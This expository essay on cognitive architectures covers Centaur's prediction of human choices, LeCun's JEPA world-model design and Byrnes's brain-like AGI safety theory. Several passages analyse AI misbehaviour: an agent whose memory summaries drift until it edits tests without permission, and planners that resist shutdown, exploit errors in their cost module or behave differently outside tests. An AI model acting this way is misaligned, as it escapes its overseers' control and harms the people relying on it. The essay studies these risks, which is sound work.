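Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggest two precautions. Developers could improve agents' memory and tools while keeping the underlying language model at the level of GPT-4, and they could have a weaker, trusted model check each plan. Developers have not followed the first suggestion and have made the models far more capable. The second is still practical, but the checker has to recognise dangers in plans that a more capable system wrote.

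### Memories that change the goal

An agent with a lasting memory can also drift from its instructions. In the shop example, the programmer agreed that one test was out of date. The agent might store this as "she agreed to change the delivery test". A later summary could shorten it to "she agrees to changes in out-of-date tests", and the next one to "change out-of-date tests". Each summary would look reasonable when the agent wrote it, but the agent would then edit tests without asking, which she had told it not to do.

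Sumers and colleagues consider it much riskier for an agent to rewrite its own procedures than to store facts or events, because rewriting can easily introduce errors or let the agent get round its designers' intentions. The greatest risk is in changes to the code that controls how the agent learns or makes decisions. In 2023 they knew of no language agent that made such changes. They inferred these risks from how the systems work and did not measure how often goals shift in practice.

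Their remedy is to decide in advance what an agent can write to. A shop assistant, for example, could add to its record of each customer's purchases but only read the stock list and its own code. Similarly, the programmer could keep her instructions in a file that the agent cannot change and have the harness include them in every call. This keeps the wording of the goal fixed, but each note the agent stores can still change what it treats as permitted under that goal, so someone has to check the notes.

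## Centaur: predicting human behaviour without a designed architecture

Developers build language agents to be useful, and seldom care whether an agent would make the same choices as a person. Marcel Binz, a cognitive scientist at Helmholtz Munich, wanted a language model that would make the same choices as people, including the bad ones. The preprint *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) presented such a model, and *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

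### Ten million choices

The training data, called Psych-101, contain 10,681,650 choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Binz's group rewrote each person's session as text. The text of one session describes two slot machines, B and C, then records that the person pressed C and lost 8 points, pressed B and got nothing, and pressed B again and won 1 point. Centaur has to predict which key the person presses next.

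The group started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They left those weights alone and added small "adapters". Each layer of Llama multiplies its input, X, by a grid of weights, W, and the adapter adds a correction to the result:

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

Training changes only L₁ and L₂, which are long grids eight numbers wide. α sets the size of the correction. If W is 8,000 by 8,000, it holds 64 million weights, while L₁ and L₂ together hold 128,000. The adapters added 0.15% to the size of the model, and training took about five days on one chip. Training penalised only errors in predicting people's responses. Nobody gave Centaur a working memory, production rules or a decision procedure.

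### How well it predicts

Binz and colleagues measured fit by the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual response. Lower scores are better. If there are two keys, a model that gives each a 50% chance scores 0.69. A model that gives 90% to the key the person pressed scores 0.11, and one that gives 90% to the other key scores 2.30.

Centaur was trained on data from 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. It scored 0.44 (lower is better), compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of task. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of 64% to what the person did, while the specialised models gave 57%. Over ten choices, Centaur's probability for the whole sequence is about three times as high as the specialised models'.

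Centaur predicted behaviour better than the specialised model in all but one of the experiments that had such a model. But each specialised model used the same parameters for everyone, whereas Centaur could use a person's earlier choices to adjust its predictions, for example if she was unusually cautious.

Three further tests used experiments that were not in the training data. The table gives the scores as typical probabilities. The rows cannot be compared with each other because the tasks differ in how many responses are possible.

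| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cover story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Changed structure (three options instead of two) | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| New domain (logic questions like those in a law school entrance test) | 19% | 15% | None |

The large gap in the second row comes partly from how the group set up the comparison. The specialised model took its parameters from a task with two options and did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. A psychologist would normally refit the model to the new task. In six further unfamiliar experiments, on topics such as moral decisions and economic games, Centaur clearly beat Llama in five.

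Binz's group also let Centaur play by itself, using its own earlier choices as the record. On one slot-machine task it earned an average of 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8.

### Whether it reads the task

Several critics suspected that Centaur relied on patterns in people's earlier choices. For example, a person who has pressed J nine times in a row will probably press it again, whatever the experiment is about. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could beat specialised models even when the text described no task. In other tasks, it did worse than the specialised models once the record of earlier choices was removed.

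The *Nature* paper contains some support for this. In two experiments, when Binz and colleagues had Centaur predict each choice without seeing the earlier ones, it only matched the specialised models instead of outperforming them.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and altered the text in three ways. They deleted the instructions, replaced them with an instruction to always answer J, or deleted everything except the keys people had pressed. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when only the key presses remained. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions.

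That conclusion is too strong. Centaur did worse with every altered text than with the original, so it had been using some of the information that the changes removed. The instruction to answer J is also a confusing test, because Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do. If the record shows a participant pressing other keys despite the instruction, the sensible prediction is that she will keep ignoring it.

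In August 2026, Oh and Gobet reported a larger test in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained 14 smaller models on the same data, ran eight of them on altered versions of 27 experiments, and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained.

| What the model could read | Advantage kept |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
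| The usual layout, but with details replaced by phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" | −12% |
| Only the choices and a list of the possible keys | −26% |

Centaur's predictions therefore depend little on the instructions, as Liu and Ding had found, perhaps because the rest of the record usually makes the task obvious. They depend heavily on what the person saw and what happened after each choice. Oh and Gobet confirm that past choices alone are enough in two of the tasks that Xie and Zhu examined, but not on average.

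The negative scores should be read with caution. A model that only lacked information could guess and score 0%. These models scored lower, so they were making confident mistakes, probably in part because the altered text was unlike anything in their training.

Oh and Gobet's results also weaken the claim that such models generalise. On familiar experiments, all 14 of their models beat the best language model that had no extra training on human choices, but only three did so on 18 new experiments. Size made little difference on familiar experiments, where a model with 0.6 billion weights and larger adapters could match Centaur, but bigger models were clearly better on new ones.

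Binz's group has answered the critics mostly through further work. Live Science asked the group about Liu and Ding's study for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no response when the article was published. Jian-Qiao Zhu, who co-wrote the paper on shortcuts, later joined Binz and many others on *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), which introduced a data set of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. According to the paper, the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant makes it match human behaviour less closely. Conversely, Centaur did about as well as Llama on most standard AI tests, so learning to predict people had not made it much more capable.

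### Perfect memory and impossible speed

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, tested whether Centaur shows human limits. People can usually repeat about seven digits. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, Centaur could recall up to 256, and Bowers's group could prompt it to respond in 1 millisecond. According to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, it recalled lists of up to 64 digits perfectly, and when it failed, it lost the whole list. People usually lose only part of it. Bowers's group had also told the model to have a perfect memory, which no person could do on instruction.

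The memory result is more damaging than the speed result. The digits are in the text that Centaur reads, so nothing forces it to forget them, whereas ACT-R's equations make forgetting unavoidable. Psych-101 includes a digit-span task, and Centaur fitted people's results well at the list lengths they had attempted. It had learned how people perform on such lists without acquiring the memory limit that causes those results.

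Centaur has no account of how long a mental step takes, so any reaction time it produces is only predicted text. Binz and colleagues did find that people were slower on choices about which Centaur was less certain. This statistical link is useful, but they had to fit it afterwards, whereas ACT-R predicts reaction times from the durations of its steps.

### Prediction and explanation

Bowers compares Centaur and the mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which can agree on the time even though they work differently. He and his co-authors argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that successful prediction does not imply successful explanation.

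Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), several of them ACT-R researchers, argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur does not rule things out, as a theory of the mind must. No serious theory allows memories to become easier to retrieve the longer they go unused, but if people's data had shown that pattern, Centaur would probably have learned to predict it just as well. Its success therefore does little to explain why human memory fades. Critics also said ACT-R was too flexible, but the problem is much more severe in Centaur.

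Orr and colleagues also point out that nobody had given people the text versions of the experiments. In a go/no-go task, for example, a person must respond quickly to one signal and hold back on another. Reading a description of the signals removes the time pressure, so Centaur and the participants were not doing the same task.

They also object that Centaur's generality is an illusion, since it only predicts the next piece of text. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) develops this into the claim that all of Centaur's experiments are one task, finishing a story about somebody in an experiment. Whether they count as one task depends on the level of description. Soar also repeats one cycle whatever it is doing, but people still count flying a plane and solving a puzzle as different tasks for Soar.

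A model that doesn't explain behaviour can still help people find an explanation, and Binz and colleagues give an example. Participants chose between two products that four experts had rated as good (1) or bad (0). The experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason at length, was given the data and generated the hypothesis that participants picked the product with more good ratings and followed the best expert only to break ties.

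Written as a formula, this rule fitted better than the three in the original study but much worse than Centaur. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not. In one, the ratings were 1, 0, 0, 1 for product A and 0, 1, 1, 1 for product B. B has more good ratings, but the person chose A, which the best expert preferred. So they replaced the strict rule with a mixture:

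score = σ × (expert-weighted total) + (1 − σ) × (number of good ratings)

The expert weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so A's weighted total is 1.125 and B's is 0.875. A wins by 1.21 to 1.09 if σ is 0.9, but B wins if σ is 0.5. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the strict rule had scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5. The mixture scored 71.7.

The formula explains what Centaur could not by proposing that people weigh the best expert's opinion against the number of good ratings, with σ measuring the balance. Centaur's predictions showed that the leftover choices were not just noise. But the researchers wrote the formula after looking at some of the choices it then had to fit, so it needs to be tested on new people. Oh and Gobet think the proper role for models like Centaur is to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and so how much a theory still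 has to explain.

*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) automates more of the process. Agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro developed theories from 50 experiments, each with 25 participants simulated by Centaur. The paper then tested the theories on ten experiments with humans and reports that theories developed this way can apply to real people.

### Rosenbloom's comparison

If a trained model predicts people better than designed ones do, researchers need some other reason to prefer a designed architecture. Paul Rosenbloom looks for such reasons in *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories* (2025). He compares cognitive architectures with "generative theories", which are mainly language models, on five criteria. He does this once for the architecture alone and once for the complete system, including all the knowledge people have added or training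 has produced.

| Criterion | Architecture alone | Complete system |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity: does it match the facts? | Hard to test for either | Testable for both, and easier to compare for language models |
| Lawfulness: does it consist of coherent general principles? | Language models | Cognitive systems |
| Usability: can people understand it, run it and get answers from it? | Language models are simpler, cognitive architectures more complete | Cognitive systems are clearer, language models more complete |
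| Beauty: does a lot follow clearly from a little? | Cognitive architectures do more, language models are clearer | Language models do more, cognitive systems are clearer |
| Comprehensiveness: does it cover everything a mind does? | Cognitive architectures | Language models |

Many of the verdicts reverse between the columns. A few equations describe a language model's design, while Soar's requires a long manual or a large body of code. Once the knowledge is added, a person can read Soar's rules but not Llama's 70 billion weights. Rosenbloom counts this against Centaur, though he likes its strategy of starting with a broad model and then improving its accuracy.

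The last row matters most for human-level AI. A basic language model has no separate parts that correspond to Soar's long-term memories, impasses or chunking. But a Soar agent that solves water-jug puzzles contains knowledge only about jugs, while Llama can attempt the puzzle, explain it to a child or turn it into a poem. Rosenbloom suggests combining cognitive architectures, which in his terms contain more of the mechanisms a mind needs, with trained systems, which cover far more of the tasks.

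These are one expert's judgements, not measurements, and he has a stake in them because he built Sigma and helped build Soar. He names Sigma as an architecture that comes close to his ideal of beauty. But he concedes that any single language model covers far more than any single cognitive system, and he says cognitive architectures lack useful benchmarks because each falls short in its own way.

### Whether language models can deliberate

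Rosenbloom's case for cognitive architectures depends heavily on two abilities he says generative architectures lack. One is "System 2" thinking, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for slow, deliberate reasoning. The other is learning while the system is in use. He allows that prompting a model to write a chain of thought adds a limited form of System 2.

"Limited" understates what the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 can do. DeepSeek-R1 proposed a decision strategy that, as far as Binz and colleagues knew, no psychologist had considered. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum reasoning effort than at low effort. Oh and Gobet also cite a study by Zhu and colleagues in which a model learned to write out its reasoning before predicting people's risky choices, and that reasoning causally affected its accuracy.

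Rosenbloom could reply that this is learned content and that the network underneath still produces one piece of text at a time. That is true, but Soar's planning also depends on knowledge, which it applies through a general mechanism, the impasse. If that counts as deliberation, a network that repeatedly reads and extends its own reasoning should count too. Soar still has one advantage, because an impasse starts deliberation automatically when knowledge runs out, whereas a language model has to learn when to deliberate.

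His point about learning holds up better. Centaur can adjust its predictions as it reads more of a person's session, but its weights don't change, so it carries nothing into the next session. The same is usually true of newer models unless a harness stores notes for them. Soar's chunking, by contrast, makes lasting changes during a task.

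## LeCun's architecture: planning with a learned world model

Rosenbloom suggested combining the mechanisms of a designed architecture with the breadth gained from training. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, had already proposed something similar. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) specifies six modules and their connections but leaves most of their knowledge to be learned through training. He calls it a position paper and says almost all of its ideas are other people's, so his contribution is mainly to combine them.

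LeCun observes that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. In 2022, he judged that self-driving systems were still less reliable despite far more practice. He thinks the teenager learns faster because she already has a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen next or what would happen after an action. She knows that taking a bend too fast will make the car skid, whereas a system that learns only from rewards may have to skid thousands of times to learn this.

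### The six modules

Suppose a household robot has to carry a full cup of coffee to a table, and there is a rug in the way.

| Module | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the state of the world from the sensors | Locates the cup, the rug and the table |
| World model | Fills in what the sensors miss and predicts the results of actions | Predicts that crossing the rug will spill coffee |
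| Cost | Gives each state a number, where lower is better | Adds to the score for spills and delay |
| Short-term memory | Stores past, present and predicted states with their costs | Holds the last crossing, which spilt half a cup |
| Actor | Proposes actions and sends the best one to the motors | Proposes two routes |
| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for the task | Makes perception look for obstacles on the floor |

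The cost module has a fixed part and a learned part:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost of a state, s. Programmers write it, and learning doesn't change it. It plays the role of pain and hunger in animals, much like the needs in Psi. TC is the critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost. It retrieves a past state and the intrinsic cost some time later from memory, then adjusts itself to predict that cost from the state. For example, a wobbling cup does no harm, but the critic can learn that a spill often follows. IC and TC are each a weighted sum of several terms, and the configurator can change the weights to suit the task.

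LeCun proposes a single world model that the configurator adjusts for each task, so that what a robot learns about liquids while carrying coffee also helps when it waters plants. With only one model, however, the robot can plan only one complex task at a time. LeCun suggests that people may have the same limitation for the same reason.

### Reacting and planning

In the reactive mode, which LeCun calls Mode-1, the robot goes straight from what it perceives to an action:

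a = A(Enc(x))

Here x is the sensor input, Enc is the perception module's encoder, which turns x into a description of the state, and A is a trained policy. If the cup starts to tip, the policy tilts the robot's hand back without predicting anything or comparing alternatives. The system can still learn from the episode by checking what the world model would have predicted against what happened.

In Mode-2, the planning mode, the actor proposes sequences of actions, the world model predicts the states they would lead to, and the cost module adds up the costs of those states. For example, the critic might add 1 for every step before the coffee arrives, and the intrinsic cost might add 10 for each full cup spilt.

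| Route | Cost of delay | Cost of predicted spill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the rug (2 steps) | 2 | 5 (half a cup) | 7 |
| Around the rug (4 steps) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The actor chooses the longer route but sends only its first step to the motors. The robot then looks again and makes a new plan, so if somebody has rolled up the rug, it can take the shorter route. Engineers call this method model-predictive control and have used it for decades. LeCun's version learns the world model and part of the cost function.

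The actor can improve a single plan step by step instead of comparing a list of alternatives. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, meaning software can calculate how a small change in an action would change the total cost. If walking slightly slower would lower the cost, the actor adjusts the plan and calculates again. This doesn't work for choices such as turning left or right, so he allows ordinary search methods for those.

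Planning is slow and occupies the system's only world model, so after making a plan, the system can train its policy to produce the same actions directly. With enough training, the robot will go around the rug without planning. Chunking serves the same purpose in Soar, but it produces a rule that people can read, while a policy stores the skill in its weights.

Longer plans need several levels of prediction. A commuter can predict roughly when she will reach the station, even if she can't predict her exact position on the road in ten minutes. LeCun would therefore stack world models, with the upper ones making coarser predictions further ahead. An "action" at an upper level, such as getting to the car, is a condition that the level below has to satisfy with more detailed actions, and so on down to muscle movements.

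### Predicting a description instead of every pixel

LeCun considers building the world model the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades. A language model can assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary, but no system can do this for every possible image. Even at 28 by 28 pixels, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images, or about 10²³⁶. A model that makes a single guess at each pixel tends to produce a blur. For example, if a car could go left or right at a fork, the guess with the smallest average error is a blend of the two outcomes.

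His solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It takes a pair of inputs, such as a video clip, x, and the clip that follows it, y. Encoders turn them into shorter descriptions, sₓ and sᵧ, and a predictor tries to work out the second description from the first. The training measures the error

E = D(sᵧ, Pred(sₓ, z))

where D is the distance between the real description and the predicted one. The extra variable z stands for whatever the first clip can't reveal. At the fork, z might be 0 for left and 1 for right, which gives two clear predictions instead of a smear. The encoders can also leave out details that are hard to predict and don't matter, such as the movement of every leaf beside the road. The price is that a JEPA can't easily generate a video of what it predicts.

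### The collapse problem

The easiest way to predict a description perfectly is to make all descriptions the same, which researchers call collapse. If the encoders turn every clip into (0, 0), the error is always zero but the descriptions are useless.

One remedy is to train on mismatched pairs of clips as well and push their error up. LeCun argues that the number of mismatched pairs this requires can grow exponentially with the length of the descriptions. He prefers to give the training four goals:

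1. Keep as much information as possible about x in sₓ.
2. Keep as much information as possible about y in sᵧ.
3. Make sᵧ easy to predict from sₓ.
4. Put as little information as possible in z.

The fourth goal closes another loophole. If z could hold the whole answer, the predictor could copy it and ignore the first clip.

VICReg, a method LeCun developed with Adrien Bardes and Jean Ponce, makes the first two goals measurable. Across a batch of clips, each number in the description has to vary by at least a set amount, and no two numbers should vary together. The table shows three sets of descriptions for the same four clips.

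| Descriptions | Standard deviation of each number | Covariance | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | All clips look the same |
| (1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, −1) | 1 | 1 | The second number repeats the first |
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 | None |

A scrambled code for the pixels could also pass these two tests, but it would be almost impossible to predict, so the third goal rules it out. The remaining information should be both varied and predictable. It may still not be what a particular task needs, so LeCun suggests extra training to predict things known to matter.

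### V-JEPA 2 and its robot arms

Meta has built several systems on this principle. V-JEPA learns by predicting descriptions of hidden parts of a video. Its successor, V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of internet video, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). It scored 77.3% on a test of recognising actions from their motion. On videos of people in kitchens, its five best guesses included the next action about 40% of the time.

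To control a robot, the system also has to predict the effects of its actions. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes V-JEPA 2-AC, a version that learned to do this from only 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. It could then plan movements for arms in unfamiliar places, without rewards or task-specific training. People supplied pictures of the goal and, for longer tasks, of the intermediate stages. The planner searched for movements whose predicted result was close to the picture. Meta reported that the arms successfully picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts.

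That is too unreliable for a household robot, but it is impressive after so little experience with robots. The result supports LeCun's claim that a system can learn most of what it needs by watching, but it doesn't show that the method is as efficient as a child. A four-year-old who has been awake 12 hours a day has had about 17,500 hours of experience, and V-JEPA 2 watched more than 50 times as many hours of video.

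V-JEPA 2-AC also covers only part of the 2022 design.

| Module | What V-JEPA 2-AC has | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | A trained video encoder | Adjustment to the task |
| World model | Short-range predictions | Several levels and several possible futures |
| Actor | A search for good movements | A fast policy learned from plans |
| Cost | The distance from a goal picture | The intrinsic cost and the critic |
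| Short-term memory | No separate module | A store of states and their costs |
| Configurator | Nothing (people choose the subgoals) | The whole module |

Some of the missing components exist elsewhere, such as critics, which are common in reinforcement learning. The largest gap is the configurator, which LeCun calls the most mysterious part of his proposal. He leaves open how it could learn to divide a task into subgoals.

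LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, which is developing world models based on JEPA. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that it raised $1.03 billion. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said that it starts with fundamental research and so, unlike a typical AI start-up, could not release a product in three months. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that LeCun gave no date for its first world model. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) summarises a September 2026 TechCrunch report that companies in this field, including AMI Labs, were keeping much of their work secret. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the missing modules AMI Labs has built.

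### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun gave two main reasons in 2022 for doubting that larger language models would reach human-level intelligence. The first is that they depend on a finite list of possible next items, which suits words but not continuous signals such as video. He added that much of common sense comes from dealing with the physical world and never gets written down. The second is that the models cannot explore different interpretations of a situation or search for the best course of action. He also thought it "essentially impossible" to give such a model a new goal while it was running.

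He has not softened this view. He told MIT Technology Review that language models can't really reason or plan because they can't predict the consequences of their actions. In a lecture reported in April (Brown University, 2026), he said that an industry with hundreds of billions invested was counting on language models to reach human-level intelligence, and called the idea "complete BS". In July he told a conference that they were a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He accepts that they are getting very good at writing code, but told Wired that this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", according to The News International.

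The main evidence against LeCun is what recent models can do, such as GPT-6 Astra's success at the ARC-AGI-3 games. The games take place on a screen, so this success is weak evidence against his claim that text is a poor source of physical common sense. The evidence against his claim about goals is stronger, since people now routinely give language agents new goals in plain English. Both LeCun and the companies he criticises have a financial interest in the argument.

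### Safety through built-in objectives

LeCun says the intrinsic cost must be impossible to change, whether by learning or from outside, to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". This cost could make a robot find people's pain unpleasant and their company rewarding, and it could be high for handling dangerous tools. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) mentions that it could also penalise breaking hard-coded rules. An agent of this kind plans only to reduce its cost, so its builders would at least know which module to examine if it behaved badly, whereas a language model's tendencies are spread across billions of weights.

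In the coffee example, if the configurator lowers the weight on spills from 10 to 2, the route over the rug costs 3 instead of 7, and the robot takes it even though nobody has changed the rule against spills. LeCun saw this danger and recommends keeping changes to the fixed part simple and making the flexible adjustments in the critic. But the critic can cause the same problem. If it adds 4 for each step instead of 1, the short route costs 13 and the detour 16, so the robot again crosses the rug. Because the guardrail is only one term in a sum, the other terms can outweigh it if they are large enough. To set a firm limit, the planner would have to reject some plans whatever their total cost.

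LeCun thinks people worry too much about machines that want power. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a drive to dominate. In their view, people have that drive because of how they evolved, and engineers don't need to build it into a machine.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give brain-like AI safe motives, thinks that a capable planner could seek power without a drive for power. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) points to hunger, pain and curiosity, three drives that LeCun proposes. A robot that wants to keep its battery charged has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it from recharging, and a curious robot has a reason to make sure nobody can keep it bored. Removing these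 drives wouldn't solve the problem, because even a robot that wants only to deliver coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off before it delivers the coffee.

People have the same three drives and are often good colleagues, which Byrnes attributes to additional built-in motives for kindness and friendship. Nobody knows how to write those motives as code. LeCun's paper describes them in a few phrases, such as feeling good "when perceiving joy in nearby humans", so Byrnes had to guess what the code might look like. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame for things like whether someone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. Developers train a network to imitate the scores, then freeze it and add it to the intrinsic cost.

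A robot with this cost module could score very well by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. It might also learn to edit films of happy people until some odd texture scored higher than any real person could. The critic is a second source of error, because it has to estimate the cost of plans unlike anything the robot has tried.

Better training data would make such errors rarer, but a planner searches for the plans that score best, including bad plans scored too highly. Suppose the network wrongly gives a very high score to one bad plan in 10,000. A planner that considers ten plans will probably never find one, but a planner that considers a million will find about a hundred, and they will outscore the good plans. A cost module that works well in a weak robot could therefore fail in a more capable one.

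A commenter pointed out that LeCun's intrinsic cost would take as input the system's own description of the world instead of raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might help the network cope with new situations. But the descriptions change as the world model learns, while the intrinsic cost has to stay fixed, so a rule written for one set of descriptions might later mean something different. One suggestion in the same discussion was to let the world model change only very slowly, so that people and safety checks could keep up, though this would give up some of the learning the design is meant to provide. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, proposes further changes to the architecture.

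Byrnes asked LeCun whether he thought the problem was worth working on. In talks later in 2023, LeCun's general answer to such concerns was that developers would get objectives right through trial and error in closed test environments. He compared the task to making laws, which also set objectives for people and for organisations more powerful than any one person.

Trial and error is a reasonable way to find faults that show up in tests. It is less reliable for a planner that can tell a test from real use, and lawmakers usually close a loophole only after somebody has used it. Byrnes agrees that a solution probably exists, since some people are kind, but he warns that kindness might depend on growing up with a human body among other people. He would therefore solve the intrinsic cost problem before building the rest. Developers have so far worked in the opposite order. V-JEPA 2-AC, for example,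 has a working world model but no intrinsic cost.

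## Brain-like AGI: where drives come from and why that matters for safety

Byrnes's objection to LeCun's design rests on a theory of where human motives come from. Byrnes, a physicist by training, sets out the theory in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of 15 posts that he substantially revised in January 2026. By "brain-like AGI" (artificial general intelligence), he means a system, not yet built, that would learn and think by principles similar to those of the human brain. It wouldn't have to simulate individual neurons, as Spaun does.

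### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which has to learn almost everything it does, and a steering subsystem, which works from birth. The learning subsystem consists of the cortex, the striatum (part of the basal ganglia), the cerebellum and some related areas, and takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he proposes that its output is no more useful to a newborn animal than random signals, and improves only with experience. The steering subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains evolved reflexes and drives, such as hunger and the dislike of pain.

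A squirrel's cortex and a person's cortex could therefore use similar learning methods and still learn very different things. In Byrnes's simplified example, the squirrel's steering subsystem rewards it for burying nuts, while the person's steering subsystem rewards her for gaining status.

The steering subsystem also does its own processing of sights and sounds. In mice, a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead connects directly to one that makes the animal run, so a mouse can flee a hawk before it has learned about hawks. Byrnes argues that evolution could not have used the visual cortex for this, because a cortex that learns from scratch stores each pattern in a place that the genes do not determine. For the same reason, the steering subsystem has no direct access to learned concepts such as debt or soy sauce.

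A brain that learns from scratch is not a blank slate, because the genes still provide the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and the speed at which each area learns. They can also determine what an animal learns. For example, a bird might hatch able to recognise a good song but have to discover by trial and error how to sing one.

### How a thought becomes an action

In Byrnes's model, the cortex produces one thought at a time, such as a plan, a memory or an idea. Hundreds or thousands of small predictors, which he calls "thought assessors", each estimate one signal that the steering subsystem may soon produce or receive, such as a sweet taste or tears. The steering subsystem combines these estimates with what it senses directly, such as hunger, and produces a "valence", a number for how good the thought is. A thought with positive valence stays and can move the muscles, while one with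 negative valence disappears and the cortex produces another. EMA also appraises events against goals, but in Byrnes's model the goals grow out of innate drives.

A toddler who has never eaten cake has no particular reason to reach for it. If she tastes some while she is hungry, her brainstem detects the sugar and produces a positive valence. The predictors adjust, so they now predict a sweet taste when she thinks of cake. The next time she sees a slice, the thought of reaching for it has a positive valence before she has tasted anything, so she reaches for it.

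Thirty years later, she is hungry in a meeting and there is one slice left. Byrnes gives no formula for valence, but suppose it is the predicted amount of food times her hunger (0.8), minus the disapproval she expects.

| Thought | Predicted food | Predicted disapproval | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep listening | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the last slice | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Offer to split it | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |

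She considers these thoughts one at a time, because each occupies much of the cortex, and ends up offering to split the slice. Byrnes thinks her wish for approval comes from the steering subsystem, just as her hunger does, although it may feel to her as if reason has defeated appetite. He also thinks that someone on hunger strike for freedom must care about their cause because of some innate drive.

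The steering subsystem can overrule what the predictors have learned. In one experiment, rats learned that when a lever appeared, they would get a squirt of unpleasantly salty water, and they kept away from the lever. When researchers made the rats short of salt for the first time, the rats approached the lever at once, before tasting the water again. This fits Byrnes's model, but it would also fit any theory in which bodily needs can change the value of something already learned.

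The predictors can also learn false associations. Someone who eats mushrooms and gets carsick a few hours later may hate mushrooms for years, even though the winding road caused the nausea.

### Evidence for learning from scratch

Byrnes's main evidence for the hypothesis is how much it explains. He has assumed it for years while trying to account for facts about the brain and behaviour, and he keeps finding explanations that satisfy him. This is weak evidence for anyone else, since he is judging his own explanations.

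Evidence from newborns is easier to check. If the cortex starts out useless, any helpful behaviour at birth must come from elsewhere. Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph concluded in 2023 that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. But experiments on babies are hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, since they may also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. By three months, a baby has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn. And even if the cortex is useless at birth, it could still have innate abilities that mature later, as teeth do.

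Another argument starts from the cortex's fairly uniform structure. Its areas handle tasks as different as vision and language, and a single learning method applied to different inputs could explain how. Opinions differ on how uniform the cortex is.

Byrnes's last argument concerns granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. The cerebellum has about 50 billion of them. Even one separate yes-or-no choice for each cell would take about six gigabytes, and the human genome holds less than one. Much of the fine wiring is therefore probably random, and cells that receive random mixtures have to learn what the mixtures mean. This is a good argument about the areas that have granule cells, but many parts of the cortex may lack them. Genes can also shape the larger pattern of connections without specifying each cell.

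Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker hold that natural selection gave the mind many specialised modules. Alan Leslie's proposed innate mechanism for understanding mental states is one such module. Other researchers compare the cortex to a neural network that evolution has trained and experience only adjusts. Byrnes agrees that people have many innate tendencies but places them in the steering subsystem. He complains that critics of pure learning, including LeCun's co-author Anthony Zador, treat the brain as a whole and never consider that the cortex and brainstem might differ completely in how much is innate.

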